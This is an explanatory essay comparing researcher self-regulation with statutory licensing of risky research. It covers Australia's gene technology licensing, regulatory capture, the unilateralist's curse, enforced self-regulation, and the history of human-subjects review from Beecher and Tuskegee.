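# Can Researchers Police Their Own Work? Self-Regulation and Statutory Licensing of Risky Research

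## What self-regulation and licensing mean

Some research can harm people who never agreed to take part in it. A modified virus can escape from a laboratory, and a published method can help someone build a weapon. Countries and professions disagree about who should decide whether such work goes ahead. Under self-regulation, the people or organisations doing the work set the rules, judge compliance and decide the penalties. Under statutory licensing, the law bans certain work without prior permission from a body that can inspect the work, refuse or suspend permission, and impose penalties. Much oversight in practice is mandated self-regulation, a middle arrangement in which a law or a funder requires the researchers' own institution or industry to oversee the work.

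A virologist might want to add an immune-system gene to a virus that infects mice, to learn how the virus might get past a vaccine. If the experiment works, she will have a strain that kills vaccinated mice and a method that someone else could try on a human virus. An Australian team accidentally made such a strain of mousepox and published the result in 2001. The people who would be harmed by a leak or misuse have no say in her plans. Someone has to decide on their behalf whether to allow the experiment, and that could be the virologist herself, her university, her funder or the state.

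### Five answers to who decides

*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) ranks five options for regulating "dual-use" research, from the least to the most restrictive. Dual-use research is work that people can use for harm as well as good. The paper focuses on eleven kinds of "experiments of concern", the first of which is showing how to render a vaccine ineffective. Each option specifies who may approve an experiment, who may publish it, whether laboratories need a licence, and what rules apply to physical security, training and background checks.

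| Option | Who decides on the experiment | Who decides on publication | Licences for laboratories or techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the individual scientist | The researcher | The researcher and journal editors | None |
| Institutional control | A committee at a university; elsewhere, the company or government centre | The researcher and editors at a university; elsewhere, the institution | None |
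| Institutional and governmental control | The same as under institutional control | The same as under institutional control | Required, from an authority independent of government |
| Independent authority | Institutional committees in most cases; the authority in hard ones, with power to overrule | The authority, in the last resort | Required, possibly from the same authority |
| Governmental control | Institutional committees may screen; government has the last word | Government, in the last resort | Required, from government |

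The top row is plain self-regulation. Institutional control is mandated self-regulation, in which the government sets rules on physical safety and bans research outside institutions, but a committee of the virologist's colleagues decides whether to allow her experiment.

In the middle row, the licence covers the laboratory and its techniques, but the university committee still rules on the experiment. This arrangement is easy to mistake for statutory licensing because it includes a licensing authority, background checks and compulsory training. Somebody outside the institution has the final say over the experiment only under an independent authority or governmental control, which differ in whether ministers can overturn a particular decision. Miller and Selgelid rejected both extremes and institutional control, and found no decisive reason to choose between the remaining two options, the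 middle row and an independent authority.

### Funders, journals and professional codes

Self-regulation usually becomes mandated self-regulation through funding conditions. American federal grantmakers have long required biosafety procedures and protections for human subjects and animals, and Bloomfield (2025) calls this federal control of research "by and through scientists themselves". Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, favour funding conditions because many life scientists depend on public money, and because a funder can step in before there are any results to argue about. They also think the burden is light. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research funder, was paying for more than 50,000 projects a year, but fewer than 800 involved the organisms and toxins that American policy covered, and reviewers classed ten of those as research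 of concern.

Journals become involved after the experiment is over. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 account of American policy, points out that editors may be unable to judge a security risk, and that nobody can do much to control a manuscript's spread once it exists. Miller and Selgelid observe that the danger in the mousepox case depended partly on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, and that the details were classified. Companies often keep their discoveries secret, in which case no editor sees them.

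Researchers have many professional codes, according to Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*. They mostly have nothing to lose by breaching one. *Scientific Misconduct*, an undated essay from the LSU Law Center, contrasts them with doctors and lawyers, whose written standards have the force of statute in most American states and who can lose their licence to practise for a serious breach. Under the independent-authority option, a code would also bind researchers by law, in industry as well as in universities.

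### A licence, step by step

Australia licenses experiments like the virologist's under its Gene Technology Act 2000. Under the version in force in July 2016 (Australian Government, 2016), nobody may "deal with" a genetically modified organism without a licence, apart from a few exceptions such as low-risk contained work, for which regulations set lighter requirements. The University of New England's *Determining a 'Dealing' in relation to GMO research* explains that conducting experiments is the first item in the legal definition of "dealing". The virologist therefore needs permission before she makes the strain.

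The researcher applies in writing and must state whether she intends to release the organism into the environment, which she does not. For contained work like hers, the regulator's office, OGTR, asks that the application go first to an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that reviews work with modified organisms. Even a strict licensing system therefore begins with something close to self-regulation, although the committee's approval does not allow her to start.

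The regulator next prepares a risk assessment and a plan for managing the risks. For contained work, it may consult the Australian states, a technical advisory committee or anyone else it thinks could help. If the virologist had wanted to release her virus to control wild mice, consultation would have been compulsory. The public would have had at least 30 days to comment, or 50 if the regulator thought the risk might be significant. The regulator must decide on contained work within 90 working days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

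The regulator must refuse a licence unless it is satisfied that the risks can be managed so as to protect people and the environment. The applicant must also be a suitable person to hold a licence. To judge this, the regulator considers the applicant's convictions over the past ten years under health, safety or environmental law, any licence that another authority has revoked or suspended, and the applicant's capacity to meet the licence conditions. The test does not include scientific merit, whereas German research ethics committees do assess a study's originality and relevance, as Salloch describes.

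Nobody can direct Australia's gene technology regulator to grant or refuse a particular licence. The government cannot appoint anyone to the post who has a financial interest in a gene technology company or has worked for one in the previous two years. These rules make the regulator closer to an independent authority than to a government-controlled one. Ministers still have one strong power. They can issue policy principles, including on ethics, that the regulator may not contradict.

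If the virologist gets her licence, it comes with conditions, which may cover the level of containment, waste disposal, record-keeping and insurance. Every licence also requires her to let the regulator's staff in to audit or monitor the work, and to report new risks, breaches and unintended effects. If her strain turned out to be far deadlier than she expected, she would have to tell the regulator.

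The regulator can suspend or cancel the licence if it reasonably believes that someone has breached a condition, or if new risks appear that the holder cannot deal with. The holder normally gets at least 30 days' notice, but gets none if delay would create an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage. Knowingly or recklessly working without a licence carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison or a fine of 500 penalty units (the unit Australian law uses to set fines). The maximum rises to five years or 2,000 units if the offence causes or is likely to cause significant damage and the offender intended or was reckless about that damage. A smaller fine applies even if prosecutors cannot show that the person knew they lacked a licence.

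The regulator can be wrong too, so an applicant who disagrees with a decision can seek an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal outside the regulator's office. If the regulator misses the deadline for a decision, the law treats that as a refusal, which the applicant can also challenge.

### The same experiment without a licence

In a country that requires no licence, the same virologist may be bound only by her conscience and the norms of her field. She then makes the decision herself, and perhaps an editor asks questions a year or two later. More often, a funder has attached conditions. *One Study, Two Paths* describes the American policy of 2012, which required agencies to check the projects they funded for any of 15 high-concern pathogens and toxins. A researcher whose project involved one had to write a plan for reducing the risk. If she could not produce an acceptable plan, the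 agency could ask her to leave details out of her publications, or it could classify the research or refuse or end the funding.

Self-regulation and licensing differ most obviously in who decides. Under self-regulation, colleagues at the researcher's own institution do much of the judging, and a committee's refusal may or may not be binding. Salloch gives an example from Germany, where doctors planning research on people must consult an ethics committee under their professional code, but the committee only advises them. If the study falls under drug law, the same kind of committee must approve it before it can begin.

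The Australian ban also applies to any person, whoever funds the work. The American policy applied only to government-funded research, so a company could run the same experiment with its own money and not have to follow the policy. Miller and Selgelid add that private research generally isn't reviewed by the kind of ethics committees that universities have. Smith and Kamradt-Scott accept that some work will escape oversight tied to funding, but they expect less of it in Australia, which has relatively few private foundations and less commercial research.

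Licensing also has a gap, because it covers only the hazard that the law names. When Smith and Kamradt-Scott looked for Australian laws that bore on the misuse of biological research, they listed one on handling dangerous agents and one on exports, but not the Gene Technology Act. They also complained that the national medical research council seemed ready to leave judgements about misuse to researchers and their institutions. A single experiment could therefore need a licence because the organism might escape, while the researchers decided for themselves whether the findings were too dangerous to share.

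The consequences of refusing to comply depend on the kind of rule. A researcher who breaks a voluntary norm risks her colleagues' disapproval. If she breaks a funding condition, she loses the grant, and the project may end or she may look for another sponsor. Refusing to comply with the Australian Act is a crime.

Licensing and self-regulation differ less than one might expect in who can see the record, because a funder can get a good deal of openness without a licensing law. Australia keeps a public register of licences that gives the holder's name, the work and the conditions, with confidential commercial information removed. Plain self-regulation requires no record at all. Mandated self-regulation is as open as the funder makes it, and NIH (2025) made it more open. From June 1, 2025, the agency undertook to publish the membership of the biosafety committees registered with it, and it expected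 institutions to post approved minutes of new meetings online. UCLA (2025) told its researchers that redactions would protect sensitive or proprietary information, but that a lead researcher's name did not count as either.

### People, projects, premises and products

"Licensing research" can mean four different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A personal licence certifies that its holder is competent and honest, as a medical licence does. It would keep a reckless researcher out but leave a careful one free to choose a dangerous experiment. Premises licensing covers locks, air filters and waste. A virologist could work in a perfectly sealed laboratory and still produce a recipe that could be used to harm people once published. Of the four types, only a project licence requires someone to review the particular experiment before it happens. It is also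 slow, because every new project needs its own decision. Product licensing comes last, when a drug or crop is ready for use, long after the researchers have made the organism and learned how to make it again.

The Australian Act combines several of these. The regulator licenses specified work, checks that the applicant is suitable, certifies facilities to a containment level and accredits the organisations that run biosafety committees. The Act also provides something close to a product licence. Once the regulator is satisfied that a licensed activity poses minimal risk, it can add the activity to an open register, which allows anyone to do it, subject to any conditions in the entry.

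Under Miller and Selgelid's middle option, an authority licenses premises and techniques and leaves decisions about projects to the committee. But they warn that by licensing only government laboratories, the authority could still decide what everyone else may study without ruling on any project.

### What it means for a system to hold

When people say that self-regulation "held" or "failed" in some episode, they may be talking about whether researchers followed the rule, whether someone found and punished breaches, or whether anyone was harmed.

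Compliance, safety and successful enforcement can easily occur without one another. The virologist might obey every rule and the strain might still escape because the rules set the containment level too low. Or she might skip the committee and have nothing go wrong. Enforcement might also succeed, with inspectors catching her and a court fining her, but only after the virus had escaped.

The number of known breaches is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on how thoroughly anyone checks for them. Australia's regulator must list breaches of licence conditions, along with the year's audits and monitoring, in an annual report that goes to parliament. A voluntary scheme with no inspectors might report no breaches and appear to have a better record.

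When a harm is rare, its absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose one system carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year and another a 1 in 1,000 chance, with each year independent of the last. The first system is ten times as dangerous, but it still has an 82% chance (0.99 to the 20th power) of going twenty years without a serious accident, compared with 98% for the second. Twenty years without an accident would therefore barely help an observer tell which system was in place.

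## The arguments on each side

Accident records do little to settle the dispute, so both sides argue mainly from what researchers and regulators know and what each group stands to gain. Defenders of self-regulation expect outsiders to judge research badly, while those who favor licensing think researchers will judge their own work selfishly, or at least too optimistically.

### For leaving the decision with researchers

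The best-known case for scientific self-government is *The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. Giving each helper a share of the pieces fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond when someone else's piece creates an opening. If a single authority directed them, the group could do no better than the person in charge. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate in the same way, by adjusting to each other's published results, and that central direction would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

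Polanyi had some evidence that nobody can plan discovery. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about practical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. That summer, the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial, and the exercise had almost no effect on the universities.

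But Polanyi was defending scientists' right to choose their problems, which a safety regulator can leave intact. It can let a virologist study whatever question she likes and still insist on better air filters. He also set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, so his argument doesn't cover a company developing a product. The relativity story also supports the other side, because scientists who can't foresee the uses of their work can't foresee the harms either. His argument does have force against outright refusals, because a regulator that forbids an experiment also prevents any discoveries that would have followed from it. In the 1960s, few people would have guessed that research on certain bacterial enzymes would give biologists their tools for cutting and splicing DNA.

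Researchers also understand the work better than legislators do, and can change their rules faster. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, politicians in five American states proposed bills that defined human cloning so poorly that they would not have covered the technique used to produce Dolly, but would apparently have made it a crime to have identical twins. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed a ban on growing genetically modified organisms that wrongly defined DNA as a protein. Bad laws can also last for decades. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but the courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress didn't change the rule until 1996.

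In all of these cases, legislatures wrote scientific detail into statutes. A licensing law can mostly avoid this by leaving each application to a regulator, as Australia's does. The objection that licensing causes delay is harder to answer. The virologist in Australia could wait more than four months for a decision on work that a self-regulating laboratory could start the same afternoon.

Supporters of self-regulation also argue that colleagues see conduct that inspectors miss, because colleagues are in the laboratory every day and an inspector might visit once a year. Polanyi described how scientists discipline each other through appointments, referees' reports and reviews of textbooks. A bad reputation also follows a researcher abroad, where her own country's law may not reach her.

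But these controls mostly concern the quality of the work. Polanyi's list of what scientists judge in each other's research includes plausibility, scientific value and originality, but not danger to outsiders. The law professor Gregg Bloche (2003), in *Rogue Science*, made the same point about scientific norms in general. They require honest data and clear methods but, unlike the much older ethics of medicine, set no limits on what people may use the knowledge for. Bloche nevertheless opposed most government limits on the substance of research because he expected them to do far more harm than good. He wanted scientists to supply the missing norm themselves, by holding back when misuse could cause large-scale harm and there were strong grounds for thinking an enemy was able and willing to cause it.

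This side also values freedom of inquiry for its own sake. Bloche recounts that during the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the Soviet delegate wanted the document to commit science to progress, democracy and peace. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, warned that such aims could become a "pretext for the enslavement of science", and the drafters attached no political conditions to scientific freedom. The danger was real, since by Polanyi's account the Soviet government stopped research in genetics for 25 years.

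Scientific freedom has never covered every method. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids experiments on people without their consent, and few scientists regard that as censorship. A licence that specifies containment also restricts only how research is done. A licence that depends on what the results would teach people is much harder to defend, because the state is then deciding which knowledge may exist. Dual-use research raises this problem, which safety rules can't solve.

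### Who controls the regulator

Even under a well-drafted licensing law, the regulator may come to serve the interests of those it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Stigler argued that an established industry often has more use for the state's power to exclude than for its money. A subsidy draws in newcomers who take a share of it, while a licence requirement lets existing firms keep newcomers out. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited truck regulation in the 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and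 could therefore compete with the trains.

Applied to research, the theory predicts that big laboratories would come to favor licensing because they can afford compliance staff and small rivals can't. This could happen even if the rules did make people safer. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has made this more moderate claim about the American rules for new drugs, arguing that large, established companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

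Stigler's general claim is too strong. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts the overwhelming evidence that private interests distort regulation, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Most of Stigler's examples also concern prices, quotas and market entry, where firms have an obvious reason to want the state's help. Capture is also an awkward argument for self-regulation, which puts the regulated parties in charge from the start. A fully captured licensing body would leave outsiders about as exposed as self-regulation does, and would do further harm by keeping out new laboratories and letting the public believe that its checks were independent.

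Politicians can also weaken a regulator without changing the law. Under President Reagan, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of their 1977 peak, then rose after a public backlash to 30% above the 1977 level in 1984 (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992, *Responsive Regulation*). The federal workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. A country can therefore have a strict licensing law and hardly any enforcement for several years. But the backlash worked because the public could complain about a public agency that was neglecting its legal duty, and voters have no similar power over a professional society.

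### For requiring permission

In 2006 Sue Mayer of GeneWatch, a British campaign group, objected to letting scientists who create new life forms act "as judge and jury". A researcher who has spent three years preparing an experiment wants it to go ahead, and her next grant and her assistants' jobs may depend on it. She can be honest and still have a conflict of interest, because her laboratory gets most of the benefits and other people bear most of the possible harm.

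Suppose a laboratory gains 10 from an experiment with a 1% chance of causing harm worth 5,000. The expected harm is 50. If the laboratory would bear only 2% of the harm, its expected loss is 1 and its expected net gain is 9, while society as a whole, including the laboratory, has an expected net loss of 40. Now suppose better containment would cost 2 and cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%.

| Choice | Laboratory's net gain | Society's net gain |
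|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment as planned | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Run it with better containment | 10 − 2 − 0.1 = 7.9 | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 |
| Don't run it | 0 | 0 |

A purely selfish laboratory would pick the first row, although the second is better for society. A regulator that refused permission outright would also be wrong, though less badly, because the best result comes from a licence that requires containment.

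Making the laboratory pay for all the damage would close the gap in principle. But if the laboratory owns only 100, a court can take at most 100, which is 2% of the harm. Victims of an escaped virus might not even be able to prove where it came from.

Defenders of self-regulation have two good replies. The first is that research can also benefit outsiders. If the experiment would help other people develop a vaccine worth more than 40 to them, it should go ahead even without the better containment. But a selfish laboratory would ignore that benefit just as it ignores the harm, so this is a reason for someone to weigh both, not necessarily the laboratory.

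The other reply is that real researchers have consciences, and in the example even a weak one would be enough. A laboratory that gave strangers' losses a fifth of the weight of its own would refuse to run the experiment as planned. A weight of about 2.5% would be enough to make it pay for the containment, which is very cheap compared with the harm it prevents. Conscience may therefore work quite well for cheap precautions, but following it is much harder when the only safe choice is to give up the project.

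Competition adds to that strain. Scientists win prizes and promotions for being first, and companies win markets. If a rival will run the experiment anyway, a careful laboratory that holds back gives up its gain of 9 without reducing the risk to the public. Every laboratory might prefer that nobody ran the experiment but still run it for fear that others will, and a law that binds all of them removes that fear.

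A profession can sometimes restrain risky research without a law, if journals refuse to publish it and funders refuse to pay for it. This works only on researchers who need journals and funders, and a company can do without either. Licensing has a similar limit, because researchers can move abroad. When some countries restricted research on embryonic stem cells, several prominent scientists moved to places that welcomed it.

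### Twenty laboratories and one mistake

In the arguments so far, the problem has come from self-interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that it can arise even if everybody cares only about the common good. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but only one person had to misjudge the risk for rabbits to ruin large areas of farmland.

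In one model, each of N people estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, each person goes ahead with a harmful project with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 64%. With five laboratories it would be 23%, and with fifty it would be 92%. The project can be likely to go ahead even though each laboratory is right 95% of the time, because only the most optimistic one has to judge it safe.

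The figure of 64% holds only if the laboratories err independently, but scientists in one field read the same papers and trust the same experts. If all 20 laboratories always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistake would be 5%. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 35%. But if a shared judgement is mistaken, all 20 laboratories proceed at once, with no laboratory among them objecting.

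If the 20 laboratories vote and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority wrongly calls the project safe is less than one in a billion. The chance rises to 5% if their errors are identical, the same as for a single laboratory, so the vote achieves nothing. A comment on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes a similar point about a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement carries little more weight than the guru's opinion alone.

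If a single licensing body were in charge and also made mistakes 5% of the time, independently of the laboratories, the chance of a dangerous project going ahead would fall from 64% to about 3%. Some laboratory would have to apply, and the body would have to wrongly approve the project. If the body relied on the same experts and made the same mistakes as the laboratories, it would add no protection.

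The licensing body can also stop a good project with one wrong refusal. Without licensing, a good project goes undone only if all 20 laboratories wrongly reject it, which will practically never happen if their errors are independent.

Suppose that of 100 proposed projects, 90 are good and bring 10 in benefit each, and 10 are bad and do 40 in harm each. Without licensing, nearly all the good projects and about 6.4 of the bad ones go ahead, for a net benefit of about 643. A licensing body that wrongly refuses 5% of good projects and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones it sees raises the net benefit to about 842. But if it refuses more than about 27% of the good projects, society would be better off without it. The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If each bad project did 400 in harm, even a body that refused everything would do better than 20 laboratories working without licensing.

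Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse of this curse, in which any one member of a group can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Research often needs several approvals in a row. If each approving body independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, five of them would stop 23% of good projects. In this example, seven bodies would leave society slightly worse off than no licensing.

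In theory, researchers could correct for the curse without a regulator if each laboratory discounted its own optimism about a project to allow for the chance that all the others had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious people should be in a simple case where both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could do this calculation, and suggested deferring to a law, a custom or a majority vote instead. They thought custom could be enough. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed early this century to screen papers for dangerous information, though no law required it.

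Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their view. Many people who are now admired acted alone and against the views of their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others, and warns that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of earlier centuries were too deferential for other reasons, so some extra boldness helped. They suspect that scientists today are much less deferential. Few of the famous examples involved exposing strangers to the risk of an accident, so they are better evidence for protecting dissent than for letting each laboratory decide how much risk to take.

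### People outside the agreement

The people who most need restraining are the least likely to follow a voluntary rule. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in 2002 that biotechnology needed "institutions with real enforcement powers". The arms-control scholar John Steinbruner later proposed licences for research on dangerous pathogens, which would have bound unwilling researchers too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each cool the planet. Four agree to obey a majority vote, but their agreement can't stop the fifth, which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

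Licensing would not stop someone determined to build a weapon in secret, who would simply break the law. But this is a weak objection where most of the danger comes from ordinary laboratories, which need premises, staff and suppliers and have a lot to lose. A better objection is that a project refused in one country may be approved in another. If 20 countries license research separately and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 64%. Treaties could fix this, but they are hard to get. Every country on record at the United Nations favoured a ban on cloning to produce a child, yet the attempt to agree one broke down over whether to ban cloning for medical research too.

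The last argument for licensing is that people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it, even if scientists judge every risk correctly. Bostrom and colleagues describe three people who could undertake a project that would affect millions. Two of the three favour it and almost all of the millions oppose it, so a vote among the three would approve it. Such a vote is also skewed, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has made a related criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of their own work on recombinant DNA.

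Polanyi would have rejected this. He accepted that his republic of science "offers no part to the popular will", and he thought that people outside science could not take part in the thinking behind discoveries. That may be a good reason to let scientists decide which theories deserve attention, but it doesn't follow that they know better than their neighbours how much danger those neighbours should accept.

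But licensing doesn't automatically give the neighbours a say. Australia's regulator can license contained work like the virologist's without consulting the public. The decision may then simply pass from one group of experts to another, although the second group answers to a parliament.

### Rules that researchers write and the state enforces

Ayres and Braithwaite thought the choice between free markets and state control was stale, since nearly all regulation mixes the two. One of their proposals is enforced self-regulation, a strict form of mandated self-regulation that Braithwaite had first set out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), with partial examples from aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. Each firm writes its own rules, which a public agency must ratify, and then enforces them on itself. If the firm fails to enforce them, the state does.

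A virology laboratory under this system would write its own containment rules, which could fit its building and its viruses far better than a general code. The regulator could reject a draft that was too lax. The laboratory's safety officer would check compliance daily, and the state would deal with any breach that the laboratory ignored.

The other half of the proposal concerns penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of responses, with persuasion at the base and rarer, harsher measures towards the top. A regulator starts gently, escalates if the firm doesn't cooperate, and eases off when it does. They call this "provokable but forgiving". A second pyramid applies to whole industries, which begin with self-regulation and face more intrusive control if they perform badly. Ayres and Braithwaite expect a regulator that can impose severe penalties to need them less often.

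The earlier example shows why the top of the pyramid matters. The selfish laboratory saves 2 by skipping the better containment but adds 0.9 to its own expected losses, for a net gain of 1.1. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 11 to deter the laboratory, which is more than the experiment is worth to it. Losing the right to run its next two experiments, worth 7.9 each, would also deter it. A regulator that can suspend a licence can therefore deter a laboratory that couldn't pay a large fine.

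This compromise has weaknesses that matter more for research than for ordinary business. Escalation depends on having a second chance. A regulator can watch a factory more closely after its first small spill, but the first escape of a dangerous virus may be the only one that matters. For the worst hazards, the regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid, making the system much like licensing. Regulators who cooperate closely with firms are also easier to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this, and would give citizens' groups a formal part in the process so that someone else watches both the firm and the regulator.

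### Where the sides disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether people have a right to a say in risks that experts judge to be small, and case histories will not settle it. Much of the rest depends on how researchers and regulators behave, which people can check.

Defenders of self-regulation expect scientists to notice dangers before anyone else and to act on them even when doing so hurts their own interests. Opponents expect restraint to last only while it requires little sacrifice, or while nobody is about to beat their rivals to a result. Cases in which scientists agreed to stop can show who joined, who stayed out, how long the agreement lasted and what ended it. It also matters which dangers the scientists discussed, since they may have been careful about accidents but said little about deliberate misuse.

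The useful evidence on licensing is how regulators used their powers. If they rejected a large share of good applications, took years to decide or could not keep up with new techniques, the warnings about inflexible law were right. A regulator that approved almost everything is harder to interpret. It might have been captured by the researchers it oversees, or applicants might have improved or dropped their weakest projects before applying. Britain is especially helpful because oversight of its embryo research passed from a voluntary authority to a statutory one, so the two can be compared in the same field.

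The calculation about the 20 laboratories raises the less common question of whether reviewers make different mistakes from the researchers they review. A committee of close colleagues may miss everything the researchers miss, and so may a government regulator advised by the same few experts. Investigations of accidents and scandals sometimes reveal whether anyone in the system had seen the danger and, if so, whether that person had the power to stop the work.

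If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, self-regulation will work better when a credible threat of state action backs it. Statistical studies of industry schemes can test this by comparing the records of members and non-members, and of schemes with and without real penalties.

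## Experiments on people and animals

Until the 1960s, American doctors who experimented on patients mostly decided for themselves what was ethical. After a series of scandals, Congress made their institutions set up committees to review such work in advance, and later did the same for animal research. Britain has licensed experiments on animals since 1876. The human cases test how well personal morality, and later committees, protected people. The animal cases allow a rough comparison between committees and licences.

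### Beecher's 22 studies

In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 studies in which he thought the investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects". According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017), they had done so without informed consent, or without any consent. The medical magazine Proto (2011) gives two examples: doctors withheld treatment from soldiers with rheumatic fever, and others performed extensive experimental X-rays on newborn babies.

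These were respected investigators who published in prestigious journals, as *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* points out. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that Beecher went through 100 consecutive articles published in 1964 in "an excellent journal" and found 12 with serious ethical problems. Colleagues had the details in print and mostly let them pass, although defenders of self-regulation expect colleagues to notice what inspectors would miss. The ethicist David Rothman later wrote that Beecher's most controversial conclusion was that these practices "represented the mainstream of science".

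Beecher still didn't ask for a regulator. His two main safeguards were informed consent and, which he thought more reliable, an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator". He also wanted journals to refuse unethically obtained results, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. His paper left out the references to the 22 studies, so readers couldn't easily tell whose they were.

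Beecher had a point about the limits of consent. A sick person who trusts a doctor may agree to almost anything, and a consent form doesn't help if the doctor leaves out the worst risk. Beecher relied instead on conscientious investigators, but those who ran the 22 studies he criticized presumably thought of themselves as conscientious too. He offered no way to identify the good investigators before someone was hurt.

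### Forty years at Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of the effects of untreated syphilis. Its doctors followed about 400 black men with the disease in Macon County, Alabama, and about 200 men without it. The men were poor sharecroppers. The doctors never told the infected men that they had syphilis, and most of those who came to the clinic thought they were getting treatment for "bad blood". In return for taking part, the men received free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance.

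The doctors expected the study to last six months. When it began, the available treatment was toxic and did little good. By 1945 researchers had shown that penicillin worked, which removed whatever excuse the study had. But the doctors didn't need new approval to continue, and they withheld treatment for another 27 years.

Many people knew about the study, since the service's doctors reported their findings in medical journals from 1936 onwards. Irwin Schatz, a doctor in Detroit, read one of these papers in 1965, wrote to protest and got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the service in San Francisco, complained to his superiors in 1966 and 1968. In 1969 they convened a panel made up almost entirely of doctors, which decided that the study should continue. Buxtun eventually took the story to the press. On July 25, 1972, the *Washington Star* ran an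 article about it by Jean Heller of the Associated Press, and the study ended within months.

Buxtun had a conscience and knew the facts, but he had no power to stop the study. The panel could have stopped it, or at least influenced those who could, but its members thought much like the doctors running it. By then the service had a policy on outside review. *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* recounts that in 1966 the Surgeon General, who headed the service, stressed the need for independent review before a project could begin. That policy applied to outside researchers whom the service funded, and the service's own study continued.

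The Tuskegee study, often cited as proof that scientists can't police themselves, is at least as strong a warning about the state, because government employees ran it and government officials defended it. A licence from the Public Health Service would not have protected the men in Macon County, who needed someone outside the service with the power to overrule it.

### How a review board works

In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking health department funding for research on people to set up review boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a report to Congress by its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the boards work.

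A researcher sends the board a detailed plan, or protocol, together with the consent form. The board has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest in the project may take part in the review. The board must find that the researcher has kept the risks as low as possible, that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, that every participant will have the chance to give or refuse consent, and that the study protects participants' privacy. It can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse. It must also review riskier studies again at least once a year.

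Under these rules, a board would have had to refuse the Tuskegee syphilis study because the men hadn't consented, and a yearly review would have raised the failure to treat them with penicillin.

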